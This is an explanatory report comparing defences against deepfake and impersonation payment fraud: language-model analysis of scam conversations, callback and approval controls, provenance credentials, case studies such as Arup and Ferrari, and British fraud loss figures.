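Colman accepts that "perfect detection may remain elusive". He wants companies to combine detectors with communication channels agreed in advance, device authentication and compulsory delays on large transfers. The HKMA recommends linking detection to transaction monitoring and manual review in "a multi-layered defence system". Erscoi and Kinnunen regard neither software nor human listeners as a "silver bullet". They favour systems that combine the two and can express uncertainty, instead of giving a yes or no as many detectors do.

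In April 2026, Zoom also went beyond alerts by partnering with World, whose biometric system checks that meeting participants are human (*Zoom Partners with World to Combat Deepfake Fraud in Video Meetings*, 2026). Colman's own advice to companies is "never trust, always verify". An employee who followed it strictly would verify a large payment whether or not the detector had raised an alarm.

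## The case for analysing the conversation

Interaction analysis examines what a caller says and asks for, so in principle it could detect deception by the same signs whether it comes through a cloned voice, a human mimic or a text message. Jessee Ho, Shweta Khushu and Shaina Raza of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, have made the fullest case for it. They want software to check whether someone is using a call to deceive, as well as whether a machine generated the voice.

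### How the argument changed

In *Detecting Deception, Not Deepfakes* (May 2026), Ho, Khushu and Raza argued that deepfake research makes a "category error" by treating one clue, that a machine made the clip, as the question that defines the problem. They said this was not an engineering shortfall, which implies that better engineering would not fix it.

They supported this with known attacks, which were caught by people who noticed something odd about the situation. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* describes three. In 2019 an executive sent €220,000 to a supposed Hungarian supplier on orders given in the chief executive's cloned voice, and a follow-up call then aroused suspicion. The other two are the Arup fraud and the failed attempt on Ferrari. Three cases are thin evidence against detectors, especially since the article doesn't say that any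 of the targets was using one.

The October version has a new title, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, and the added "Just" reflects the change in the argument. Ho and colleagues now base it on the gaps in external validity (recognising fakes on real calls) and consequential validity (preventing the harm). This argument is easier to defend because it leaves open how much a better detector would help.

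The October version still claims that even a perfect media-based detector "would not stop" attacks like the one on Arup. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because a correct warning during the call might have sustained the employee's earlier suspicion.

Both versions propose running interaction analysis alongside media forensics, not in place of it.

### Standing, cooperation and pressure

The proposed analysis has three layers, each based on an existing theory of how people use language or influence one another.

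The first layer examines single utterances. It draws on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a way of doing things. The philosopher J. L. Austin began the theory and John Searle developed it. Searle distinguished five kinds of act. Assertives make claims about the world, directives request or order something, commissives commit the speaker to a future action, expressives convey a feeling, and declarations change an institutional fact, as when a chair closes a meeting. Each kind is valid only under certain conditions. An order, for example, requires a speaker with the authority to give it. An impostor who tells Dana to pay a supplier lacks that authority, however convincing the voice is.

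However, a transcript doesn't show whether the condition holds, because the real Martin could use exactly the same words. Ho and colleagues therefore treat a claim of identity as something to check by other means, such as a callback or a question about shared history. Software can look for indirect signs, including vague answers to questions, unprompted self-identification and resistance to being checked. If given the company's rules about who may order a payment and how, it could also compare the request with them. So the first layer already depends on verification, and it works better the more information the software has about the company.

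The second layer analyses the whole conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people normally cooperate in conversation, and described this cooperation in four maxims: give the right amount of information (quantity), be truthful (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). A fraudster may break these maxims with evasive answers, abrupt changes of subject or scripted-sounding speech.

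Honest people often break the maxims too. Sarcasm is literally untrue, and politeness is often unclear. Grice called such open violations "flouting", and listeners understand them easily, whereas a fraudster's violations are covert. Ho and colleagues accept that software that cannot tell the two apart would raise too many false alarms to be workable, and they list this among the problems still to solve.

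The third layer assesses pressure on the listener using the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence: reciprocity, commitment, social proof, authority, liking, scarcity and unity. Any one of these is ordinary in office life, so the assessment depends on how hard the caller pushes and how many principles appear together. In one example on the project page, a supposed chief executive combines three in a few seconds by ordering an immediate transfer (authority), mentioning that the finance team knows about it (social proof) and allowing one hour (scarcity).

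### A fake chief executive, line by line

The following invented call shows how the labels work. Someone claiming to be Martin rings Dana, and the table gives the caller's side of the conversation.

| What the caller says | Speech act and its condition | Conversational norm under strain | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dana, it's Martin, your chief executive. I'm about to go into the board." | Assertive: he must be Martin | Quantity: Dana knows Martin's job | Authority |
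| "I need £180,000 with a new supplier by four." | Directive: he needs standing to order this payment by phone | None | Authority, scarcity |
| "Finance and legal have both agreed it." | Assertive: it must be true | Quality: he offers no evidence | Social proof |
| When Dana asks what the money is for: "You're the one person I can rely on." | Expressive: he must mean it | Relation: he hasn't answered | Liking |
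| When Dana offers to ring back: "No, just send it. I'll do the paperwork tomorrow." | Directive and commissive: he needs standing, and must intend to do the paperwork | Quantity: he gives no reason for refusing | Authority, scarcity |

The first three lines could easily come from the real Martin on a busy afternoon. The last two are more suspicious, because the real Martin could say what the money was for and would normally have no reason to refuse a callback. They appear only because Dana asked. If she had said "of course" and opened the payment screen, the software would have had little to analyse except an abrupt order with a deadline.

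None of the labels depends on how the caller produced the voice. Ho and colleagues raise the possible objection that nothing in the framework is specific to deepfakes, and reply that cheap impersonation in live calls has made an old problem urgent. For a company trying to prevent fraud, the lack of specificity is an advantage, since most business email compromise probably involves no deepfake.

Software still has to turn the three layers into one decision. The May version suggests a weighted combination, plus an override that raises the alarm if a single layer scores very high. The October version leaves the method open. One candidate is a rule known as noisy-OR, which treats each layer as an independent clue:

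$$P = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)$$

Suppose the fake Martin scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 on the three layers, while the real Martin, in a hurry, scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A simple average gives 0.60 and 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the impostor. Noisy-OR gives 0.94 and 0.84 and flags both. Averaging, however, can miss a fraudster who scores high on only one layer. The override would flag him, but it might also flag the real Martin. Choosing between these rules requires labelled examples of genuine and fraudulent calls, which hardly anyone has.

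### What tests on scam conversations have found

Nobody has tested the three layers as a working system. Ho and colleagues describe their evaluation framework as conceptual and say that the benchmarks it needs do not yet exist. They therefore have not compared their method with a detector that examines only the media, and cannot say how many more frauds their method would stop. The nearest evidence comes from language models that read transcripts of scams. Most of these models were told to look for fraud but were not given any theory of speech acts.

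In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave five language models transcripts of Chinese phone calls one turn at a time, as software on a live call would receive them. After each turn, the model had to answer "fraud" or "safe". The models caught between 98% and 100% of the scams. At least 94% of their alarms were correct on transcripts of real calls, but for most of the models this fell to only 70–77% on synthetic calls.

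The synthetic set was harder because its normal conversations included suspicious words by design. In one, an airline agent was helping a customer change a flight, and the detector raised the alarm when the agent said "payment". One model, ERNIE-3.5, caught every synthetic scam but, judging by its 79% accuracy and 70% precision, also flagged about four in ten normal calls.

A Korean test shows the same weakness more starkly. In *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision*, Sim and Kim (2025) collected 219 transcripts of real scam calls, wrote 35 more and compared several detectors. KoBERT, a fairly small Korean language model, scored 98.5% when the harmless calls were everyday conversations and customer enquiries. Sim and Kim then wrote 58 harmless calls that resembled scams, such as a genuine police summons or a friend describing a fraud attempt. When these were mixed with 54 scams, KoBERT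 scored 56%, little better than chance.

Larger models did much better. GPT-4o reached 99.1% on the difficult set, which is one mistake in 112 transcripts, and a small Llama 3 model that Sim and Kim had fine-tuned reached 94.6%. These are the best results from several ways of splitting the transcripts, and GPT-4o scored as low as 90.2% with the same instructions but shorter pieces. People had also corrected the transcripts by hand, whereas software on a live call would have to use uncorrected ones.

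Sim and Kim gave the models 11 written criteria, such as a supposed investigator telling the victim to withdraw savings. The criteria raised the fine-tuned model's best score from 91.1% to 94.6%, which modestly supports the idea that software does better when told what to look for. But the criteria describe concrete steps in known scams, whereas Ho and colleagues propose general features of language and influence. None of the 11 covers a chief executive who asks an employee to pay a supplier.

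The best false-alarm figures come from text chats. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) tested the system they describe in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* on 128 scam conversations, 110 of them real, and 150 harmless ones. It caught 126 of the scams and wrongly flagged four harmless chats (2.7%). On a separate set of 76 harmless chats that opened like scams, it flagged five (6.6%). Adnan and colleagues call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for false alarms in practice, but with so few chats the true rate on similar material could be as high as 14.5%.

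A version of the system that saw only the last six messages caught just 61% of the scams, because the incriminating parts often came earlier. The full system keeps a running summary of the conversation instead. It also looks up the web addresses, phone numbers and brands that the sender mentions. Without those lookups, it caught just as many scams, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 6.7%. Facts from outside the conversation helped to clear innocent people, as one would expect if words alone cannot establish who is speaking.

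Patient attackers are harder to catch. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,350 simulated chats in which language models played attackers and victims. The attackers posed as recruiters, journalists or funding agencies and tried to obtain sensitive information. Given one malicious and one harmless example, GPT-4o classified only 66.8% of the test chats correctly. It performed worst on chats where the attacker had built trust but had not yet obtained much information.

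The same researchers built a system in which small models separately examined the attacker's tactics, the information exchanged and the victim's personality, and a larger model made the decision. Accuracy rose to 81.3%. Of all these tests, this comes closest to what Ho and colleagues have in mind, and the gain is encouraging. However, the researchers gave the system the victim's personality in advance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that.

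These studies used models now well behind the best available, so accuracy has probably improved. But the false-alarm rate depended heavily on what the innocent conversations were like, and newer models would still face that problem. A finance department's calls are full of talk about payments, suppliers, account numbers and deadlines, so they probably resemble the difficult test sets more than the easy ones. None of the studies tested calls inside a company, and Shen and colleagues explicitly excluded deepfake video calls.

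### Warning before the money moves

Accuracy on a finished transcript is little guide to whether a warning would arrive before the decision point. Shen and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and early warning by letting their models answer "uncertain" and wait for more of the conversation. ERNIE-3.5's precision on synthetic calls rose from 70% to 85%, but across the five models the share of scams caught fell to between 90% and 98%. Warnings also came later. In one call from a fake police officer, the original version raised the alarm at the sixth utterance and the more cautious version at the tenth, when the caller asked for the victim's identity card details.

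*Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul et al., 2026) tests whether models can predict what a scammer will do next. It contains 5,645 synthetic Chinese scam calls and labels each of the scammer's utterances with a tactic, such as building trust, applying pressure or isolating the victim. Models estimate whether the caller is about to extract information or demand money. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A bank can hold a payment, but that does not stop a victim from reading out a password.

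In 40 test calls, the scammer collected information first and demanded money later. One model warned at least one turn before the demand in 75% of these calls. Another did so in 93% of the 27 calls that went straight to money, but in only 18% of the calls that began with information gathering. These groups are small, and every call in the benchmark is a scam. Lee and colleagues limited false alarms to 10%, but they measured that rate on scam calls that never reached the harm in question, so nobody knows how often these models would interrupt an innocent conversation.

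*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) uses speech and also finds that useful predictions are possible before a call ends. It does not measure how long after the deception starts these predictions arrive, and it recommends using them to prompt a review, not to block calls automatically.

Consumers can already get warnings of this kind. Google began testing them on Pixel phones in the United States in November 2024, using a model that runs on the phone. Fraud is easier to detect in consumers' calls than in calls to Dana's employer in at least one respect, because a stranger who claims to be from the bank and wants a transfer is nearly always a fraudster, while real chief executives ask their staff to make payments every week.

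### Bosses who really are in a hurry

Real executives also demand secrecy, for example before an acquisition, and don't always give accounts staff their reasons. Ho and colleagues answer that a genuine urgent request stays coherent and allows verification, while someone making a deceptive one tries to prevent verification. This distinction is sensible but imperfect, because the real Martin may refuse a callback when he is about to board a plane, and a confident impostor may agree to one and hope that Dana doesn't make the call.

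If a caller's willingness to be checked is the best sign, Dana can also test it herself by checking the caller. The software is then most useful for prompting her to check on calls where she otherwise wouldn't. A false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve and does much less harm than blocking a legitimate payment, so a company could tolerate more of them. How many it could tolerate before staff began ignoring them is a separate question.

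Norms of conversation also vary between cultures. In the October paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their theories reflect mainly Western habits of communication. In a workplace where subordinates rarely question a superior, a string of unexplained orders may be normal, and software that expected discussion would flag many legitimate managers. The Chinese and Korean studies do not settle this, because they tested whether models recognise scams, not whether Grice's maxims apply to Chinese or Korean conversation.

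The labels are partly a matter of judgement. When two people independently assigned tactics to a sample of the calls in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two language models reached 0.94. Consistent labels are convenient for training software, but the models may agree because they share the same tendencies. Ho and colleagues concede that deception is harder to label than media manipulation, and suggest starting with simple signals such as coercive wording.

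Analysing every call also raises privacy concerns, because it means transcribing even those about salaries, illness and grievances. Ho and colleagues call for consent, processing on the user's own device and keeping as little data as possible. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes an adjustable tool for sanitising calls before scam detection. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the phone label the tactics and send only the sequence of labels, not the words, to an outside service.

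That protection can make predictions much worse. With both words and tactics, the strongest model in Lee and colleagues' realistic test scored 0.60 at predicting an imminent demand for money, on a measure where guessing would score about 0.02. With the tactics alone, a similar model scored 0.08. Running a capable model entirely on the company's own machines seems a better compromise. Adnan and colleagues designed their system to allow this, except for looking up names and contact details online.

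Fraudsters will adapt as well. Ho and colleagues expect this, and accept that interaction analysis will find nothing if an attacker imitates a normal interaction on all three layers. The company would then have to fall back on media forensics. But a fraudster who drops the four o'clock deadline to seem normal gives Dana time to think, mention the payment to a colleague or ring Martin, so the software may do some good even when it raises no alert. The request for money is much harder to disguise than the caller's manner, because the caller eventually has to name an account.

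### When only one side speaks

The Arup meeting would have been difficult for interaction analysis. If the police are right that it was a recording, the software would have had no answers to check for relevance and no reaction to a hard question. It could still have detected an apparent finance chief giving payment instructions and ending the meeting abruptly. It might also have flagged the lack of real exchange as suspicious, although in many genuine meetings a senior person talks while everyone else listens.

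The text messages, with their secrecy and repeated payment instructions, contained more evidence of fraud. To connect them with the meeting, a system would have needed access to the employee's email or texts, the video call and the instant messages, which may have been on services that Arup did not control. A warning about the first message would also only have confirmed what the employee already suspected.

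## The case for verifying identity and controlling payments

The Arup employee was right to suspect the first message, but then trusted the request because the faces were familiar. Supporters of verification and payment controls argue that nobody should send a large sum because of how a caller looks, sounds or behaves. They say the money should move only after someone has confirmed the request through a separate channel that the caller did not supply, which is known as out-of-band verification.

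Under such a rule, Dana doesn't need to work out whether Martin's voice is real. Dana rings back about every payment above a set limit, including those Martin really ordered, so he has no reason to take the call as an accusation. Like interaction analysis, the rule works whether or not the fraudster used a deepfake.

Ho and colleagues come close to this position in their advice to designers, although their main interest is interaction analysis. They think easy verification helps a user in doubt more than "a confidence score handed to a user mid-call". They also propose three labels for a caller's claimed identity: valid, invalid and unverified. A claim is unverified if nobody has checked it or the caller refuses a check. A company that pays only on "valid" would withhold payment until Dana had rung back, whether the caller was the real Martin or an excellent clone.

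### Shrinking the chance to check

Ashraf, who runs a digital marketing agency and chairs the Pakistan chapter of the AI society AAAI, argues in *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) that companies are defending the wrong thing, because most security spending goes on detection while the attacker's real target is the victim's decision. In his model, the attacker researches the victim, profiles the person to be impersonated, makes the voice or face, moves the victim between channels, applies pressure, limits the victim's chance to check, obtains the payment, and then hides the money or comes back for more.

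He calls the cutting-down stage "decision compression" and regards it as his main contribution. In this stage, the attacker deliberately reduces the time and channels the victim has to confirm who is asking. The two-line text on Dana's phone did much of this. Deadlines, demands for secrecy and the supposed sender's rank all contribute. The attacker can also occupy the channels the victim would normally use, so that the email, the video call and the chat messages all lead back to the same people.

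The idea is useful, but its numbers are proposed, not measured. Ashraf sorts attacks by the time between first contact and compliance: under five minutes is "immediate", five to thirty minutes "compressed", up to a day "same-day" and anything longer "multi-day". He predicts that attacks which switch channels at least twice will leave victims less time. So far he has applied the scheme to only one incident, the Arup fraud, and has run no experiment.

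Even that one case doesn't fit well. Ashraf codes the time available as "compressed" and notes that it was same-day, but by most reports the employee made the transfers over about a week, which left plenty of time to phone London. Secrecy and rank probably did more than time pressure to prevent a check. Ashraf also cites an experiment in which, after week-long conversations, a language model got 46% of people to comply with a request, compared with 18% for human operators. Those people also had time to check, so an attacker who builds enough trust may not need to rush anyone.

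Ashraf proposes a routine called "Calm, Check, Confirm". An employee waits at least five minutes before starting any high-value payment, verifies the request using contact details stored beforehand, and gets approval from a second person who verifies it separately. The wait is based on the psychological theory that people act automatically under pressure and start to deliberate once they pause, but Ashraf has not compared five minutes with one minute or an hour. He makes the testable prediction that companies with a compulsory pause will lose money to such frauds less often than similar companies without one. He also claims that a company with these rules is safer than one with sophisticated detectors and no pause, which is plausible but untested.

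### How each check interrupts the fraud

Suppose again that a caller who sounds like Martin wants Dana to send £180,000 to a new supplier by four.

To check a payment request from Martin by callback, Dana hangs up, finds Martin's number in the company directory, calls it, and reads out the amount, payee and account number. The fraudster can fake the number on Dana's screen but normally can't control where Dana's own call goes. The real Martin says he didn't order the payment, which ends the attack. Dana must ignore any number given in the message or the original call, because the fraudster would answer it. Dana must also ask about the full details of the request. In a parcel scam described by Stajano and Wilson, the fake courier asked the real manager only whether he wanted the parcel.

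A callback costs a few minutes of two people's time, and it may delay the payment if Martin really is in a board meeting. Companies therefore need a deputy who can confirm requests on his behalf. Whether the check is worth making depends largely on the sum. Let *q* be the chance that a request is fraudulent, *e* the share of frauds that a callback would stop, *L* the loss and *k* the cost of the call. The callback pays for itself when

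$$q \times e \times L > k$$

If a callback costs £20 and stops half of frauds (both invented figures), making one for the £180,000 payment is worthwhile when more than one such request in 4,500 is fraudulent. For a £500 invoice, the threshold is about one in 12. It therefore makes sense to set a limit below which staff can pay without calling anyone. Fraudsters can split a large sum into small ones, so the limit should apply to the total going to a payee over some period, not to each transfer.

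**Shared-knowledge question.** Dana asks the caller about something that only Martin would know. Cloning a voice does not give the fraudster Martin's memories, so the caller has to guess, stall or hang up. This is the easiest of these checks because it takes seconds and needs no second channel. But the answer has to be private and must not appear in an email account the fraudster might have read. Many accounts staff have never had a private conversation with the chief executive. They could agree a code word instead, though someone then has to keep it secret and change it from time to time.

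**Two-person approval.** Dana enters the payment, and the bank's system holds it until a second authorised employee, Priya, releases it. Priya also rings Martin before releasing it. The attacker now has to deceive two people, which Ashraf expects to take much more effort than deceiving one. The check takes up Priya's time, and the company has to arrange cover when she is away. A very small firm may have no second person to approve payments. Priya's separate call is the most important part, because if she and Dana each rely on the other to check, both will approve a payment that neither has verified.

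In a **payee-name check**, Dana enters the supplier's name and account details, and Dana's bank asks the receiving bank whether they match. Dana sees the result before sending any money. The British version is called Confirmation of Payee. The check works well against a fraudster who sends a real supplier's invoice with altered bank details, because the account will usually be in another name. It does little if the fake Martin names a new supplier that the fraudster controls, because the name and account will match. The check takes almost no time, but some honest businesses will fail it because they trade under a different name from the one on their account, and staff who see many harmless mismatches may start ignoring them.

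With a **payment delay**, the company or its bank holds the first large payment to a new account for, say, 24 hours. The caller's deadline passes without the money moving, and Martin may come out of his meeting or mention that he has never heard of the supplier. A hold helps only if someone uses the time, so it works best alongside a callback. It also has to outlast the deception. At Arup, where the employee kept paying for about a week, a one-day hold could have saved at most the last few transfers. The delay mainly burdens honest suppliers waiting for their money and companies that have to complete a purchase on a fixed date.

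### The chief executive who rang the real Johannes

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to an account in Hungary because he believed the chief executive of its German parent had phoned to ask for it. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the caller gave him an hour to pay a Hungarian supplier. The director recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The Daily Herald's *An AI first*, a Washington Post story, adds that the payment was supposedly meant to avoid late-payment fines and that the bank details came by email. The director later called the request "rather strange", but at the time he felt he had to comply.

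The thieves called again to say that the parent company had sent the money back, and called a third time later that day to ask for another payment. The reimbursement hadn't arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number, so the director became suspicious and phoned his boss. In an email that his insurer shared with the newspaper, he wrote that the fake "Johannes" called and demanded to speak to him while he was still on the phone with the real one.

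A callback exposed the fraud, but only after the first payment had gone out. The same call an hour or two earlier would have saved €220,000, and a one-day hold on the first transfer probably would have too. Two-person approval might also have helped, if the second person hadn't simply deferred to the head of the company. The money went from Hungary to Mexico and then disappeared, but the insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the whole loss.

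Nobody recorded the call, and no forensic examination has confirmed that the thieves used AI. That claim comes from the insurer, whose fraud expert believed they had used commercial voice software. The case supports callbacks equally well whether the voice came from software or a talented mimic, but if it was a mimic, the case is not evidence about deepfake detectors.

### A book recommendation and a two-minute interview

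The Ferrari attempt of July 2024 also began with text messages. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes WhatsApp messages to an executive from an unfamiliar number, with a picture of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to get ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement and asked for "utmost discretion". The impersonator then called. He said that he was using another phone because the matter was confidential, and that a deal with possible complications in China required a currency hedge.

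The executive apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. The question was a good test because the conversation was recent and nobody could find the answer by watching Vigna's interviews.

But the executive asked it because he already had doubts. The request itself had surprised him, and he had begun to notice slightly mechanical intonation in the voice. So he seems to have done some informal deepfake detection first, and a supporter of better detectors could reasonably claim part of the credit. A clone without those flaws might have left him less inclined to ask. A company that wants the protection of such questions therefore has to require them for certain requests, whether or not anyone feels uneasy. (The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the incident, and Ferrari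 declined to comment.)

In the third case, a Tokyo IT company held an online job interview in March 2026 with a man who said he had grown up in the United States and wanted to work entirely from abroad. Asia Today's *'Fake Applicants' with AI-Made Faces* (2026) reports that when the interviewer told him the job required commuting, he excused himself and left, ending the interview after about two minutes. The interviewer then looked up the professional profile listed on the applicant's CV and found that it belonged to Kenbun Yoshii, the head of another software company. Yoshii watched the recording and concluded that someone had used AI to copy his face from public photos and videos.

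Ho and colleagues present this as a case of resistance to in-person verification. That reading is a little generous, because the company was stating a condition of the job rather than trying to verify anyone, and an honest applicant who lived abroad would also have withdrawn. The interviewer's search afterwards established that the identity was false. Three organisations then examined the video for a newspaper, and their verdicts ranged from possibly AI-generated to almost certainly forged. Press reports raised the possibility of a North Korean scheme to place IT workers in foreign companies, but the AI Incident Database's *Purported Deepfake Applicant Reportedly Impersonated Tokyo IT Executive Kenbun Yoshii* (2026) notes that current reporting does not definitively link this applicant to the North Korean government.

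Requiring people to appear in person is still a strong control, because software cannot make a stranger look like Yoshii in an office, but it is expensive for a company that wants to hire remotely. It also protected only the company that required it. After Yoshii appealed for information, he received numerous messages from other firms saying that someone with the same name had applied to them too.

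Attacks that somebody stopped make poor statistics. The public hears about Ferrari because an executive asked a clever question and it worked. If an impostor somewhere has answered such a question correctly, the victim may not know it yet, or may prefer not to tell a reporter. Ho and colleagues say that public case reports are sparse, lack full transcripts and cannot be sampled systematically, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Some attacks would also have failed without any check, because the target was on holiday or had no power to pay. To find out how much a check adds, a researcher would need to compare similar attacks on people who use it and people who do not:

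$$\Delta \text{APR} = \text{APR}_{\text{defence}} - \text{APR}_{\text{control}}$$

The attack prevention rate (APR) is the share of attacks that end without the harmful action. If staff with a callback rule stopped 90% of simulated attacks and staff without one stopped 60%, the rule would have raised the APR by 30 percentage points. The three cases above have no baseline APR for this comparison.

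### Official advice

The Hong Kong government's June 2024 reply about the Arup case lists checks that police recommend to the public. Police advise people to ask a video caller to turn their head in different directions, watch for anything odd in the picture, and use the conversation to test who is speaking. Anyone who receives a video or audio recording of a relative or friend asking for money should verify the request with a phone call. The police also advise against answering video calls from unknown people, and offer a search tool called Scameter and a telephone helpline for people who are unsure.

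Of these, only the phone call takes the decision away from the caller. The head-turning test has become less reliable. Ko Echizen, an information security professor at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, told the Japanese press in 2026 that such gestures used to reveal deepfakes, but that the results are now hard to tell from real video by eye. He recommends combining professional conversation with several methods of authentication. The test might still have exposed a recording like the one at Arup, if the employee had dared to interrupt.

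In a 2025 warning, the FBI advised people to verify suspected AI voice messages through known contact numbers, according to Ashraf. For recruitment, Masaya Takahashi of the security vendor Trend Micro advises firms to strengthen account authentication and hold interviews face to face.

### Proving where a file or a call came from

A company can also look for proof of where a video came from, rather than for signs that it is fake. Provenance credentials are signed metadata that record a media file's origin and edits. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program that supports C2PA computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs both the fingerprint and the record with a secret key. Other software can then confirm who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since.

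This can be strong evidence when the credential is present, but its absence proves very little. Re-encoding the file or recording it from a screen strips the metadata, as Ho and colleagues point out, and plenty of genuine video never had any. If someone shows Dana a clip in a video meeting, the credential is lost whether that person is a fraudster or an honest colleague.

Credentials also establish a file's origin, not the intent behind it. A fraudster can sign a video with their own key, and the signature will be valid. Dana can't use a real, signed recording of Martin praising a supplier to check whether today's bank details are right. Citing work by NIST, Ashraf reports that people distrust even authentic content more when a label marks its provenance as falsified or incomplete than when it has no label. He predicts that attackers will exploit this by deliberately corrupting credentials,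 but has no data yet on whether they do.

Authenticated calling applies a similar idea to phone numbers. In the United States, phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's company attaches a digital signature to the call and the recipient's company checks it. The highest level of signature means the caller's company knows the customer and knows they may use that number. Lower levels mean it can vouch for less. The system makes it harder for a stranger to call Dana using Martin's number, but it only covers calls over the telephone network, not WhatsApp calls or Teams meetings.

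Caller authentication would not necessarily have helped in either of the voice cases above. The man posing as Vigna used an unfamiliar number and gave a reason for it, and the last call to the energy company came from Austria. An authentication system could have correctly confirmed that both callers were entitled to use their numbers. Authentication is useful when combined with a company rule that executives may give payment instructions only from numbers in the directory. If strangers cannot easily fake those numbers, a call from any other number is a reason to stop. The rule would still not catch someone else calling from Martin's phone.

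### Ways round the checks

Each of these controls replaces trust in a face or voice with trust in something else, such as a phone number, an account or a colleague, which attackers can target instead.

A callback works only if the number Dana dials reaches Martin. An attacker who diverts Martin's calls, or persuades a phone company to move his number to another phone, may answer in his voice. An attacker might also change the number in the company's records weeks beforehand. Ashraf predicts that criminals will increasingly answer verification calls with cloned voices as callbacks become normal, but he gives no examples. Such an attack takes more preparation than calling Dana, and companies can make it harder by restricting who may change contact details and by confirming any change through the old details.

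Hijacked accounts are a more familiar weakness. If a criminal has taken over Martin's email account, a reply to his real address may go to the fraudster. A message in the company's chat system is no safer if the same password opens both. A fraudster with access to past emails can look up the answers to many shared-knowledge questions. For a large payment, Dana needs a channel that stays secure even if Martin's email account is compromised.

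Fraudsters can also supply a false confirmation before anyone asks for one, as the fake lawyer allegedly did by phone in the American case Heaton describes. Staff need to know that an incoming call like that one is not a callback, and that confirmation counts only if they initiate it.

Two approvers offer much less protection if one deception reaches both. Suppose an attack would fool any one employee 20% of the time. If Dana and Priya judge it independently, it fools both in 4% of attempts. Now suppose that in half of the attacks they join the same fake meeting, and either both believe it or neither does. Those attacks fool both of them 20% of the time, which raises the overall success rate to 12%, three times as high. The Arup case shows how this could happen, since the fraudsters reportedly invited other employees to the call. Priya should therefore stay out of the meeting and start her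 check from the company's records.

A company can also lose money when verification works. If a fraudster has convinced the real Martin that a worthless supplier is genuine, Dana's callback will reach him, he will confirm the order, and both approvers will release the money in good faith.

One-time passcodes, which banks send to customers to confirm card purchases, illustrate what can happen when criminals learn to evade a control. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking trade body, says that criminals now trick customers into handing over the codes, but it also credits the codes and related measures with reducing the average loss. The average loss on purchases made with stolen card details fell from £300 per case in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases more than doubled, to about 3.2 million, and total losses hardly changed, going from £432.3 million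 to £423.5 million. Criminals may have found it harder to take large sums and responded by taking small ones more often. Losses might have been far higher without the codes, but the totals alone can't show whether that is true.

### What British loss figures show about payee checks and delays

Britain is a good place to look for an effect of payment controls. The Payment Systems Regulator's *International Fraud Awareness Week* states that Confirmation of Payee covers more than 99% of payments there, and banks publish detailed figures on authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending money.

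UK Finance reports that losses from this kind of fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Losses from most types in which a criminal diverts money meant for somebody else fell to their lowest since comparable records began in 2020. Invoice and mandate fraud, which includes altered bank details, cost £41.3 million. CEO fraud, the category closest to Dana's case, cost £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. But losses rose 35%, to £437 million, in frauds where the intended payee receives the money and turns out to be dishonest, as in investment scams.

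This is roughly what one would expect if name checks worked. UK Finance thinks the checks and on-screen warnings may help to catch diverted payments, whereas a victim who trusts the payee is likely to carry on regardless. But it also credits customer education and other investment by banks, and criminals may have moved to investment scams because they pay better. The CEO fraud total is also so small that a single loss the size of Arup's, about £20 million, would have more than quadrupled it.

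A related policy has been properly evaluated. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of APP fraud, which gives them a financial reason to prevent it. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that losses over Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rule took effect. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* adds that the number of scams fell by nearly 35,000 and that the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved most.

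UK Finance, whose members pay the reimbursements, says the payments are "not stopping the fraud". This contradicts Frontier's account less than it seems to, because Frontier estimated the effect of one policy on one payment system, while UK Finance added up all reported losses, including investment scams that may have begun years earlier.

The reimbursement result suggests that payment firms can reduce fraud when they have to bear its cost, but it does not show which of their measures reduced it. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists both Confirmation of Payee and the law on delaying payments as outside its scope. In *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, the Payment Systems Regulator says its survey shows name checks having "a positive impact for consumers", but consumers' survey answers do not measure money saved.

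The closest thing to evidence on delay comes from bank branches. Under the Banking Protocol, staff who suspect that a customer is being defrauded call the police before the money leaves the account. UK Finance says the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and saved £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, a couple who had already paid roofers £16,000 came in to withdraw another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside. Police arrested two people. The figures have no comparison group, so some customers might have changed their minds anyway. Branch cashiers can also see when a customer is frightened, whereas a company's payment system cannot see Dana.

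## How reliable artifact detectors are on real calls

Callbacks, second approvers and waiting periods slow every large payment, including genuine ones. If a media-forensic detector worked well enough on live calls, a company could limit those checks to calls the detector flagged. The first point of dispute is therefore whether detectors perform as well on real calls as they do on prepared clips.

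### Five assumptions about fakes

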